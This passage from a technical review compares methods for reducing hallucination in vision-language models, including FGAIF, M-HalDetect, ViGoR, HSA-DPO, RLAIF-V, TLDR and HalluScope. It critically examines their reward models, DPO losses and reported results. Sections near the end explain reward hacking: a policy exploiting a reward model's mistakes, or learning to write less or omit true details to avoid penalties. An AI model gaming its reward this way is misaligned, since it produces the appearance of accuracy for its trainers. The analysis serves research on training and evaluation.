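The existence reward matters most. Removing it eliminates almost all of the improvement in CHAIR$_i$ and most of the improvement on POPE and MMHal-Bench. The CHAIR results show little sign that the other two reward models make up for the loss, even though an invented object can also trigger the attribute and relation labels.

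Removing either the attribute or the relation reward has a smaller effect. On MMHal-Bench, it raises the hallucination rate by eight or nine percentage points, or about eight questions, which could be chance. FGAIF reports only one figure per measure for each variant, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary if Jing and Du trained the same variant again.

Jing and Du interpret these results as evidence that each reward model gives feedback on one kind of hallucination. But removing a reward model also makes the total reward smaller relative to the KL penalty, so the policy has less incentive to change. This could be why results without the attribute reward got worse on POPE, whose questions are only about whether objects are present. MMHal-Bench scores for each variant, separated by question type, would be a better test. If the attribute reward mainly prevents attribute errors, removing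 it should lower scores most on attribute questions, but the preprint reports only overall results.

The comparison with the coarse reward matters most because it comes closest to testing fine-grained feedback itself. The coarse reward also learned from AI-made labels, so the difference isn't due to human labelling. With one score per response, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 60%, only seven percentage points below the rate without reinforcement learning and far above FGAIF's 36%. CHAIR barely changed, and the sentence-level FaithScore fell slightly. Similarly, LLaVA-RLHF's reward, which was trained on human feedback, improved MMHal-Bench scores but barely changed how often the model hallucinated.

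*Fine-Grained Verifiers* (2024) supports the same conclusion with a different method. Its experiments indicate that coarse feedback tracks hallucination only weakly, while token-level feedback tracks it better.

The comparison still doesn't show which feature of FGAIF is responsible for the difference, because the coarse variant lacks both the segment scores and the separate hallucination types. Jing and Du also trained that variant with Sun and colleagues' procedure, so its reward model may have learned from comparisons of whole responses instead of labels. Two more runs would have helped. One would use a single reward model to predict whether each segment contains any hallucination, which keeps the dense reward but drops the types. The other would keep all three reward models but give the sum of their scores at the end of the response, which makes the reward sparse. Wu and colleagues' detoxification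 experiment isolated the effect of reward timing, but only for text.

Jing and Du's conclusion that fine-grained AI feedback has an advantage over human feedback has the same problem, because FGAIF differs from LLaVA-RLHF both in who gave the feedback and in how detailed it was. The coarse variant of FGAIF, which used AI feedback with one score per response, had a CHAIR$_i$ of 4.7 and a POPE F1 of 81.4. LLaVA-RLHF, which used human feedback at the same level of detail, had almost the same scores, 4.6 and 81.5. This suggests that the level of detail matters more than the source of the feedback, although the two methods also used different prompts and different amounts of training.

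### Older models and a stronger verifier

All the models in the comparison date from 2023, and even the best made many mistakes that newer models avoid. The results don't show how much the same rewards would improve a policy that starts with fewer hallucinations. Such a policy would produce fewer false segments for the reward models to learn from, and the verifier would probably miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

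FGAIF also used a verifier, LLaVA 1.5, that was probably better than its policy. Jing and Du did not test LLaVA 1.5, but Yu and colleagues' annotators found that it hallucinated in fewer of its MMHal-Bench answers than the larger LLaVA-RLHF did. FGAIF may therefore have worked partly by passing a newer model's abilities to an older one. Using LLaVA 1.5 as both policy and verifier would show whether the method can improve a model without help from a better one.

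## M-HalDetect, ViGoR and HSA-DPO: segment labels without proximal policy optimisation

Segment labels can also reduce hallucination without PPO. M-HalDetect (2023) is a set of human labels used both to choose the best of several responses and to train a model with a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor a sampling loop. ViGoR (2024) uses sentence scores to select examples for ordinary supervised training. HSA-DPO (2024) uses sentence labels to correct responses, then trains on pairs of original and corrected versions.

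### M-HalDetect: human labels on parts of sentences

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had InstructBLIP describe 4,000 MSCOCO photographs four times each, which gave 16,000 descriptions. Ten annotators, who had all passed a training course with at least 85% accuracy, then sorted parts of each sentence into four classes:

- Accurate: the objects, their properties and their relations match the image.
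- Inaccurate: something doesn't match, or an interpretation of the image is implausible.
- Analysis: a subjective remark or interpretation, such as "creating a cosy atmosphere".
- Unsure: a last resort for parts the annotator couldn't judge.

The inaccurate class includes false objects, attributes and relations, so unlike FGAIF's labels, these show where an error is but not its type. Words that annotators left unmarked count as accurate, so any hallucination they overlooked became an example of correct text.

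Gunjal and colleagues built reward models by replacing InstructBLIP's output layer with a classifier. As in FGAIF, one pass over a description gives a prediction at the last token of each segment. They trained on 3,200 of the photographs and tested on the other 800:

| Segment | Accuracy with two classes | Accuracy with three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| Part marked by an annotator | 83.9% | 77.2% |

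The two-class models count segments labelled analysis as accurate. The segment-level models did better, but they relied on boundaries marked by annotators, which a new response doesn't have. Gunjal and colleagues therefore used whole sentences to select responses, and counted a sentence as inaccurate if any part of it was inaccurate or unsure.

They also chose the three-class model despite its lower accuracy. The two-class model gave very high scores to analysis, so it favoured descriptions with more interpretation and fewer checkable facts. The three-class model keeps analysis separate and finds inaccurate sentences about as well as the two-class model.

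### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection, also called rejection sampling, leaves the vision-language model unchanged. The model generates $n$ responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the best one. If $p_j$ is the reward model's probability that sentence $j$ contains no hallucination, the score of a response with $m$ sentences is

$$\text{score}=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_j$$

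and a lower score is better. Two sentences with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.40. Because the score is an average, a response isn't worse merely for being longer. But adding two more sentences at 0.9 would lower the score to 0.25, so safe sentences can partly hide a doubtful one.

To test the method, annotators marked descriptions of 50 other MSCOCO photographs. The hallucination rate was the number of inaccurate words divided by the number of words not labelled as analysis. InstructBLIP's ordinary descriptions had a rate of 29%. The rate was 18% for the best of 16 descriptions and 13% for the best of 64, and the paper reports the latter as a 55% reduction. The worst of 64 had a rate of 47%, so the same model's responses to one prompt vary widely in accuracy.

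The reward model also reduced hallucination in models whose outputs it had not been trained on. Choosing the best of 16 responses lowered LLaVA's hallucination rate from 19.5% to 16.6% and mPLUG-Owl's from 52.4% to 29.3%. The relative drop for mPLUG-Owl is 44%, although the paper reports 57%.

Best-of-64 sampling generates 64 responses for every answer, and each further response helps less than the one before. Gunjal and colleagues consider this too slow for practical use and suggest using the same reward model for reinforcement learning as a next step.

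### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It has the same goal as PPO with a KL penalty, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the starting model. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, begins with the exact solution to that problem. For a reward $r$ and a penalty weight $\beta$, the best possible policy is

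$$\pi^*(y\mid I,x)=\frac{1}{Z(I,x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(I,x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. The formula says to take the starting model's probabilities and raise those of high-reward responses. It is no use for computing the policy, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible text. But one can solve it for the reward:

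$$r(I,x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)}+\beta\log Z(I,x)$$

The usual loss for a reward model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. $Z$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward gives the DPO loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid I,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid I,x)}\right)$$

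Training starts with $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If, after some training, the first logarithm is 2 and the second is −3, their difference is 5. Multiplying by $\beta=0.1$ gives 0.5, and the loss is 0.47. Logarithms of −1 and −6 give the same loss. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable.

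A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so ordinary DPO lowers the probability of every token in the rejected response, including the correct ones. How much this matters depends on the pair. If the two responses begin "A cat is lying on a red couch" and "A cat is lying on a blue couch", the tokens before the colour add the same amount to both terms and cancel, so the model learns mainly about the colour. If the wording differs throughout, the loss doesn't distinguish the differences that mattered from those that didn't.

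Researchers have made DPO more specific in two ways. One is to build preference pairs that differ only where the error was. Yu and colleagues did this in RLHF-V with human corrections, which they gave extra weight in the loss. The other is to apply the loss to each segment separately.

### Fine-grained DPO

Gunjal and colleagues took the second route, because M-HalDetect has labels for parts of a description but no pairs. For segment $y_j$, let

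$$r_j=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid I,x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid I,x,y_{<j})}$$

where $y_{<j}$ is the text before the segment. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta r_j)$ for an accurate segment and $-\log\sigma(-\beta r_j)$ for an inaccurate one, with $\beta=0.5$. The first falls as the segment becomes more probable than it was under the starting model, and the second falls as it becomes less probable. Segments of other classes don't count.

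In the earlier cat response, this loss lowers the probability of the words about the blue couch and raises the probability of the words about the cat. PPO would also penalise the words about the cat unless the value function had predicted the penalty. The fine-grained loss avoids this, but it also doesn't penalise earlier words that made the error more likely. Because there is no corrected version to compare with, the loss doesn't directly raise the probability of "red".

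Annotators evaluated the results in the same way as those from best-of-n selection. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, and at temperature 1, it samples tokens according to their probabilities.

| Method | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, temperature 0 | 29% |
| Best of 16 | 18% |
| Best of 64 | 13% |
| Fine-grained DPO, temperature 0 | 17% |
| Fine-grained DPO, temperature 1 | 25% |
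| Fine-grained DPO that penalises analysis, temperature 0 | 30% |
| Fine-grained DPO that penalises analysis, temperature 1 | 42% |

The reported 41% reduction is the drop from 29% to 17%, and it holds only at temperature 0. At temperature 1 the rate was 14% below the baseline, but that comparison is harsh because the baseline is InstructBLIP at temperature 0. All these figures come from 50 photographs, and Gunjal and colleagues give no margins of error.

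Penalising analysis removed the whole benefit. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis. If training makes that sentence less probable, the model continues the description, runs out of accurate details and hallucinates more.

They also noticed that descriptions became slightly more generic after training and may have become less precise. The hallucination rate doesn't penalise this, so a correct but vague description such as "an animal on some furniture" would have a rate of zero.

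### ViGoR: scores that select training examples

*ViGoR* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, ECCV 2024) combined human judgements with an automatic object detector. Fifteen professional annotators spent about three weeks reviewing 15,440 descriptions that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA had written for MSCOCO photographs. They classified the error in each faulty sentence as a false object, a wrong attribute, a wrong relation, a wrong location or an unreasonable conjecture. They also noted whether the sentence was creative, rated how detailed the whole description was and listed what it had left out.

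A second copy of LLaVA learned to reproduce these judgements in words. It receives the image, the description up to and including a given sentence, and an instruction to assess only that sentence. The earlier text makes clear what words like "it" or "the other one" refer to. The model needs a separate pass for each sentence, while FGAIF's reward models score all segments in one pass.

The automatic part needs no annotators. A standard language tool picks out the nouns in a description, and Grounding DINO, a detector that can search an image for any named object, checks whether each one is there. This method can't check attributes or relations, so Yan and colleagues also kept the human labels.

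The selection then works as follows:

1. LLaVA writes five descriptions of each of 25,574 photographs from ADE20K, a collection of complex scenes.
2. The reward model and the detector score all of them. Yan and colleagues add up the penalties from both, after scaling each by how much it varies.
3. The description with the smallest total penalty wins. Positive scores only break ties.
4. A clean-up step deletes every sentence that mentions an object judged absent.
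5. LLaVA trains on the remaining text as if a person had written it.

This method uses best-of-5 selection, then trains the model on the selected descriptions so that it doesn't need five attempts per answer afterwards. The sentence scores decide which descriptions the model imitates, but they don't enter the training loss. Within a selected description, the model learns to imitate true and false statements alike, except in sentences that the clean-up removed. Because the clean-up removes whole sentences, it would delete the entire cat response over the television, including the correct mention of the cat.

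GPT-4V ranked four versions of the model from 1 (best) to 4 on descriptions of 300 photographs. The full system averaged 1.97, the version with only the detector 2.24, and the version with only the human-trained reward model 2.55, so the cheaper signal did better by itself. Since the four ranks always add up to 10, plain LLaVA must have averaged about 3.2. GPT-4V ranked the models on seven criteria, including hallucination, attributes and detail, but the full system averaged between 1.96 and 1.99 on every one. The detector-only version also beat the human-trained one on attributes, which the detector can't check. The seven rankings may therefore reflect one overall judgement rather than separate assessments of each criterion.

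On MMHal-Bench, LLaVA's score rose from 1.3 to 1.6. Yan and colleagues report 1.4 for LLaVA-RLHF trained with reinforcement learning but without extra supervised data. They also report that LLaVA's average F1 on POPE rose from 67.8 to 83.8, slightly above the 82.7 of LLaVA-RLHF with the extra data. However, their published accuracy and precision imply an average F1 of about 81, not 83.8. The improvement over LLaVA is large either way, but the lead over LLaVA-RLHF is doubtful.

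ViGoR also compares detailed and coarse labels. Yan and colleagues trained another reward model on one label per description, negative if any sentence had an error. On MME, a set of short questions about objects, counts, colours, text and other content, LLaVA scored 960 without a reward model, 1,027 with the coarse one and 1,309 with the sentence-level one. This agrees with FGAIF's result for its coarse variant. The paper presents this as a comparison between human-trained reward models, but 1,309 is also the score of the complete system, which includes the object detector. If only the sentence-level version used the detector, the comparison overstates the value of detailed labels. The coarse label also works poorly for long descriptions, since most contain some error and would all be labelled negative.

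### HSA-DPO: detect, rewrite, compare

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) replaced the annotators with AI models, as FGAIF did. HSA stands for "hallucination severity-aware". The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025.

HSA-DPO starts with a small set of labels from proprietary models. For image descriptions, GPT-4 received the text of the description and a human-made list of objects, attributes and positions from Visual Genome, the source of the photographs. For questions that require reasoning, GPT-4V received the image itself. For each sentence, the model gave the type of hallucination (object, attribute or relationship), a reason, and a severity of 1 for a minor detail, 2 for a noticeable error or 3 for an error that changes the viewer's understanding of the scene. There were 6,000 descriptions, according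 to *RLAIF-V*.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a detector on these labels, starting from the open model InternVL-Chat-Plus. Given an image and a sentence, it writes out the type and severity of any hallucination, with reasons. On MHaluBench, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, its F1 on single claims was 85.5, compared with 81.6 for GPT-4V using visual tools. The detector can outperform a model from the family that produced its training labels because GPT-4 had the Visual Genome annotations when it made them. On a second test, which the researchers labelled by hand, the detector classified 87.3% of segments correctly, compared with 63.3% for GPT-4V. GPT-4V caught nearly every hallucination, but only by flagging many correct segments too.

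To build the preference data, the detector marks the errors in a response, and the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 rewrites the response to remove them. The rewrite becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one. Xiao and colleagues put the cost of 16,000 such pairs at $600, compared with $1,600 for feedback from GPT-4V and $4,800 for feedback from people.

Finally, they changed the DPO loss so that severe errors count for more:

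$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid I,x)}-S\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid I,x)}\right]\right),\qquad S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the severity of sentence $j$, with 0 for a correct sentence, and $T$ is the number of sentences. Dividing by $T$ stops long responses from getting a high weight just because they have room for more errors.

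Ordinary DPO is the case $S=1$. A description of five sentences with one major error has $S=3/5=0.6$, so the loss penalises it less than ordinary DPO would. When $S$ is not 1, the terms for the correct words that open both versions also no longer cancel, leaving these words with a net weight of $1-S$. At $S=0.6$ this weight is 0.4 and the words become more probable, but at $S=2$ it is −1 and the loss makes them less probable even though they are correct.

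The results for LLaVA-1.5, all in percent, include versions without parts of the method:

| Training | Object HalBench: responses with a false object | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| Rewriting without the detector | 42.1 | 32.4 | 52.1 |
| Coarse feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0 | 27.3 | 53.6 |
| Ordinary DPO on the rewritten pairs | 6.7 | 15.5 | 47.8 |
| HSA-DPO | 5.3 | 13.4 | 47.3 |

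These figures amount to reductions of 89% on Object HalBench and 63% on AMBER. The paper's abstract gives 76.3% and 36.1%, which don't match its table.

The detector contributes most. Without it, the rewriting model has to find the errors itself, and training on its corrections barely helps. Detailed feedback also reduced hallucination more than coarse feedback did, but the model trained on coarse feedback mentioned 53.6% of the objects in the AMBER images, while HSA-DPO mentioned only 47.3%, so part of the difference in hallucination may come from HSA-DPO describing less. Performance on relations and actions improved little, which Xiao and colleagues attribute partly to the rarity of relationship errors in the preference data.

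Severity weighting added little to ordinary DPO, and a later experiment found no benefit. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the 8,386 pairs that Xiao and colleagues had released. The share of responses with a false object on Object HalBench fell from 53.0% to 37.7% with ordinary DPO and to 38.0% with severity weighting. If the test has 300 responses, as the rounding suggests, that is a difference of one response. On AMBER, severity weighting did better by 0.1 points. Both reductions on Object HalBench are far smaller than those Xiao and colleagues report. The settings may explain the gap, since Alqahtani and colleagues trained for one pass over the data and ran each version once, but the original result looks less secure.

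### RLAIF-V: claims checked separately, responses compared whole

*RLAIF-V* turns each claim in a response into a yes/no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?", and rejects the claim if an open vision-language model assigns "no" a higher probability than "yes". It prefers the response with fewer rejected claims, discards the location of the errors, and then trains on the pairs of responses with ordinary DPO.

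Both responses come from the model in training, with the same prompt and settings, so they share its style and differ mainly in content. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the preferred responses with human-written corrections. The corrections were more accurate, but the trained model did worse. On Object HalBench, 25.7% of its responses had a false object, compared with 10.1% when both training responses were its own. The researchers suspect that the model learned superficial features of the human text. Rewriting may have the same weakness, though HSA-DPO's rewriter is closely related to the model it trains.

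Training runs for four rounds. In each, the latest model answers 4,000 new prompts, and the verifier, LLaVA-NeXT with 34 billion parameters, judges the answers. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the share of responses with a hallucinated object on Object HalBench fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. When people looked for hallucinations of any kind, the share fell only from 67.1% to 44.5%. Hallucinations of the common MSCOCO objects that Object HalBench checks are evidently easier to correct than other hallucinations.

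A model trained with DPO can also score responses, because the log ratio in the loss acts as a reward. *RLAIF-V* uses this score for best-of-32 selection, which lowered the two figures further, to 6.8% and 39.7%. The raw score favours short responses because it is a sum over tokens. In a best-of-64 test, the chosen responses were 7.7 words shorter than ordinary ones. After the researchers divided the score by the number of tokens, the chosen responses were 3.9 words longer than ordinary ones.

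### Cost, stability and fresh responses

PPO keeps several models running at once. FGAIF needed the policy, its starting version, a value function and three reward models, and the policy had to generate new responses throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and the starting model. ViGoR's final training took seven hours on eight A100 processors, and *RLAIF-V* reports six hours on a similar machine, but collecting the *RLAIF-V* data took another 48 hours. DPO reduces the compute needed for training, but not the work of generating and checking responses.

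DPO is also easier to get working. The original DPO paper reports that the method matched or beat PPO-based methods on text with almost no tuning, while Gunjal and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as unstable and brittle. ViGoR's training is simpler still, because the model only learns to imitate selected text.

The main advantage of PPO is that the policy learns from its own current responses. If it stops hallucinating televisions and starts hallucinating lamps, the lamps appear in the next batch and can be penalised. M-HalDetect and ViGoR use responses the model generated before training. HSA-DPO's rejected responses also come from the original model, and its preferred responses come from the rewriter. As the policy changes, this data matches its behaviour less and less closely.

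*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) argues that DPO depends heavily on data close to what the model itself would write. In its method, an expert model corrects the responses, and the policy is trained before DPO so that it would plausibly produce both the originals and the corrections. With 4,800 examples, the method did better on over half of the hallucination benchmarks than DPO methods that generally used more than 10,000. The four rounds of *RLAIF-V* address the same problem by replacing old responses with new ones, which brings DPO closer to PPO but requires more generation and labelling.

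PPO has less of an advantage when the reward models stay fixed, as they did in FGAIF, because they may score new kinds of error poorly.

### What a fixed dataset prevents

Under PPO, if the policy writes text that the reward model overrates, the high score trains it to write more of the same, which also scores highly. DPO on a fixed dataset avoids this loop because no model scores the policy's new text. ViGoR uses a reward model, but only once, on five samples from the original LLaVA. A mistake in the reward model can decide which of the five is chosen, but the policy is never rewarded for new text that exploits the mistake. Best-of-$n$ selection similarly limits exploitation when $n$ is small, but a larger $n$ gives the reward model's mistakes more chances to decide the outcome.

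Some reward hacking remains possible with DPO. It raises the probability of whatever distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones, which may not be accuracy. If the preferred responses were usually shorter, the policy could lower its loss by writing less. *RLAIF-V* guards against this by dropping pairs until the average difference in length is below one word. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open the question of how over-optimisation would appear in DPO.

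A fixed dataset also leaves wrong labels uncorrected. If HSA-DPO's detector fails to flag a fork that isn't in the photograph, the rewriter leaves it in. Both versions then mention the fork, so the pair does little to train the policy to drop it. If the detector instead flags a real remote control, the rewriter removes it, and the policy learns to leave out something true. Such false alarms could explain some of the fall in Cover, although a cautious policy would produce the same fall.

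Alqahtani and colleagues looked for such mistakes in the released pairs. Two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini, checked whether each preferred response was an improvement. Both rejected the same 568 pairs, or about 7%. When the prompt included two worked examples, this rose to 1,254, or 15%. The true error rate is uncertain, because the judges' verdicts depended so much on the prompt and no person checked them. Alqahtani and colleagues then repaired some of the rejected pairs, removed the rest, and trained on the resulting data with another severity-based loss. The model trained after the stricter check did worse on Object HalBench, with a false object in 40.3% of its responses, compared with 36.0% after the looser check.

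### Direct comparisons

None of these papers trains the same model on the same segment labels with both PPO and DPO. Jing and Du compare FGAIF with LLaVA-RLHF, which also uses PPO, but not with any DPO method. Gunjal and colleagues built a reward model suited to PPO but did not run PPO. Yan and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues, include LLaVA-RLHF in their tables, but it was trained on whole-response comparisons, so any improvement over it could come from the labels, the algorithm or the starting model.

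Comparing published scores doesn't fill the gap. On MMHal-Bench, FGAIF had a hallucination rate of 36%, *RLAIF-V*'s 7-billion-parameter model 32%, and HSA-DPO with LLaVA-1.5 48%. But FGAIF started from an older and weaker model, and GPT-4 graded the models in separate rounds, whose results can differ noticeably. For the larger LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues reported a rate of 57%, while *RLAIF-V* reports 62.5%.

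The closest controlled comparison is in M-HalDetect, where fine-grained DPO and best-of-n selection used the same human labels and starting model. DPO at temperature 0 did about as well as the best of 16 responses and somewhat worse than the best of 64. Gunjal and colleagues attribute the gap to DPO learning only from the responses in its dataset, while selection can use any response the model can produce. PPO would also let the model learn from new responses, but this experiment can't show whether that would close the gap.

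Newer work has mostly refined the offline approach. *HII-DPO* (2026) builds its training data around images designed to induce hallucinations. It reports reductions in hallucination of up to 92% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, with small losses on some general question-answering tests.

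## TLDR and HalluScope: how accurately models locate and classify hallucinations

A dense reward penalises whatever its detector flags, so a detector that flags the wrong words causes training to penalise them. FGAIF's preprint gives no accuracy figures for its reward models, but two later projects measured their detectors' accuracy in detail. TLDR (token-level detective reward) judges every token of a response. HalluScope marks hallucinated spans of text and sorts them into 12 types. Neither project used its detector to train a policy. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a similar tool for text. It distinguishes the tool from a reward model because the tool is meant to show where hallucinations occur, but adds that it could supply token-level rewards.

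### TLDR: token labels from altered captions

Marking false words by hand is slow, so in *TLDR*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) started with correct captions and added errors to them. Some captions came from DOCCI, a set of about 15,000 images with long human-written descriptions. Llama 3.1, a text-only language model, wrote the others by combining question-answer pairs about an image into a paragraph.

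Llama then changed one or two details in each caption, such as turning "a red apple" into "a green apple". Comparing the two versions gives every token a label, false for the changed words and true for the rest. A language model also checked the changes and removed those that only rephrased the original. The changes covered eight kinds of error, including wrong objects, attributes, counts, spatial relationships and text in the image. This produced over 650,000 altered captions and about 1.2 million altered answers to short questions.

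TLDR is a vision-language model with a new output layer that gives each token of a response a probability of being true. Fu and colleagues trained one version from PaliGemma, with 3 billion parameters, and another from Llama 3.2 Vision, with 11 billion. They also trained ordinary reward models on the same data, with one verdict per response. The test used altered DOCCI captions that the models had not seen in training (all figures in percent):

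| Detector | Token accuracy | Sentence accuracy | Response accuracy | Average precision on false tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR, 3B | 98.6 | 86.5 | 83.1 | 41.3 |
| TLDR, 11B | 98.9 | 90.8 | 88.2 | 45.7 |
| One verdict per response, 3B | – | – | 81.1 | – |
| One verdict per response, 11B | – | – | 86.7 | – |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 95.5 | 66.9 | 52.9 | 19.7 |

The token accuracy overstates how well the detector finds hallucinations. More than 95% of the tokens were true, so a detector that never flagged anything would also score above 95%. Sentence and response accuracy are lower because a sentence or response counts as false if any token in it is false, so one mistaken flag can misclassify the whole sentence or response.

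Average precision is more informative. The detector ranks tokens from most to least suspicious, and the metric averages the share of correct flags as the detector moves down the list to catch more false tokens. A random ranking would score about the share of tokens that are false, here under 5%. TLDR scores far higher, at 41% to 46%, but many of its flags would still be wrong.

Token labels also made verdicts on whole responses 1.5 to 2 points more accurate, but the effect varied with the kind of error. In a breakdown that appears to be for the smaller version, TLDR classified 90.6% of responses correctly when the possible error was a wrong object, compared with 73.2% for the model that gives one verdict per response. For spatial relationships, TLDR was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the other model and 50% for guessing. A reward for relations, like the one in FGAIF, depends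 on the kind of judgement where TLDR was least accurate.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The following example is illustrative, with invented figures. A policy writes 1,000 segments, of which 5% are false. The detector catches 80% of the false segments and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 false segments | 40 | 10 |
| 950 true segments | 95 | 855 |

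Only 40 of the 135 flags (about 30%) are correct. True segments far outnumber hallucinated ones, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones. The detector's accuracy is 89.5%, below the 95% it would get by never flagging anything.

A policy can still learn something useful from such flags. If each flag subtracts one point from the reward, a false segment lowers the reward by 0.8 points on average and a true one by 0.1. Replacing a false segment with a true one therefore raises the expected reward by 0.7 points.

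But if the reward consists only of penalties, as FGAIF's does, omitting a true segment also raises the expected reward, by 0.1. If the detector often flags small objects, the policy will learn to stop mentioning them, whether or not they are in the image.

The share of correct flags also depends on how often the policy hallucinates. About 27% of the descriptive segments from FGAIF's starting model contained a hallucination, as measured by FaithScore. At that rate, three quarters of this imaginary detector's flags would be correct. If training brought the rate down to 1%, only about 7% of its flags would be correct. A detector that works well at the start of training can therefore become unreliable as the policy improves, even if its error rates stay the same.

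### TLDR on captions that models wrote

Llama's alterations may be easier to find than real hallucinations. Llama changed the text without seeing the image, while a vision-language model's errors often fit the scene and may come from image details that the detector also misreads.

Fu and colleagues had three people check TLDR's verdicts on 100 images from WinoGround with captions by three vision-language models. They report sentence-level false negative rates of 8.7%, 10.5% and 9.8%, but these rates are hard to interpret. The paper treats a true token as the positive class, so a "false negative" could be a true sentence that TLDR flagged, though the term would usually mean a hallucination that TLDR missed. The paper also doesn't say whether the rate is a share of all sentences or only of the false ones.

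Other results suggest that TLDR misses many real errors. It flagged only 25 of GPT-4V's 800 captions for WinoGround images, or about 3%. On AMBER, which checks only objects, 30.7% of GPT-4V's responses contained a hallucination. The images and prompts differ, but those differences alone can't easily explain a tenfold gap. TLDR may still be able to rank models. Across ten models, those with a lower rate of flagged tokens tended to score higher on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images. The correlation was 0.90 after taking the logarithm of the rate.

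By marking suspicious words, TLDR helped GPT-4V correct its captions and helped people correct captions faster. When GPT-4V received its 25 flagged captions with the marks, it revised 21, and human judges found 12 better, 7 equally good and 2 worse. Without the marks, it revised 15, and only 2 improved. Three annotators also corrected captions from PixelProse, a collection of model-written image descriptions. They took 33 seconds per caption with TLDR's marks and 111 seconds with only a verdict on the whole caption. Fu and colleagues did not compare the quality of the annotators' corrections, and annotators who follow the marks could overlook errors that TLDR missed.

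Training the detector also changed the vision-language model inside it. Fu and colleagues put the original output layer back and kept a quarter of the weight changes. On counting questions from BLINK, a test of visual perception, the 11-billion-parameter model's score rose from 55.0% to 67.5%. They attribute the gain to the fact that learning to judge a token as true also makes the model more likely to generate it. Keeping all the changes sometimes hurt performance. PaliGemma's counting score, for example, fell from 69.2% to 12.5%. The paper also reports that the share of PaliGemma's responses containing a hallucination fell from 17.5% to 4.0%, but it used TLDR itself to measure this.

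Fu and colleagues designed TLDR for reinforcement learning on a policy's own responses, but the paper includes no such training. They leave token-level PPO and DPO for future work.

### HalluScope: 12 types of error

Jin and colleagues released HalluScope in July 2026. It draws on eight existing datasets covering image description, general visual questions, mathematics, text in images and spatial reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro inserted and marked several hallucinations in each correct model answer, and marked the existing errors in wrong answers. A little under half of the training examples contain inserted errors. After automatic checks, 28,399 examples remained, of which 733 became the test set.

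Six of the types are perception errors: a wrong object, misread text, or the wrong number, colour, shape or position of a single thing. The other six are reasoning errors: wrong numerical or spatial relations between things, faulty logic, miscalculation, false background knowledge and misunderstanding the question. These types cover a much wider range than FGAIF's three.

The labels are imperfect. Three people each checked the same 100 test examples and accepted the labels in 80, 80 and 76 of them. At least two accepted the labels in 86 cases, but the published agreement rates imply that all three did so in only 54. Jin and colleagues attribute most disagreements to the type of hallucination rather than its location, since a wrong number, for instance, can be a misperception or a miscalculation.

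### How the detector's own reward works

HalluScope comes in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, built on Qwen3-VL. Both versions train first on the labelled examples with supervised learning, then with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several outputs for the same input and compares their scores. The detector outputs a copy of the response with tags that mark each hallucinated span and name its type.

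An output with invalid tags gets a reward of zero. Otherwise, the reward is

$$R=0.7\,r_{\text{det}}+0.3\,r_{\text{cls}},\qquad r_{\text{det}}=\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{(i,j)}\text{IoU}(p_i,g_j)\right]\exp\!\left(-\frac{(n-m)^2}{m}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of spans in the reference labels and $n$ is the number the detector marked. The sum runs over the best one-to-one pairing of marked spans $p_i$ with reference spans $g_j$. IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of tokens in both spans divided by the number in at least one of them. The classification reward $r_{\text{cls}}$ is the same average overlap, but it counts only pairs with matching types and has no exponential term.

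The exponential is the count term. It equals 1 when the detector marks as many spans as the reference contains, and it falls as the two counts differ more in either direction. Without it, extra spans would not lower the score, because the average divides by the number of reference spans. A detector could then mark almost everything and still score well.

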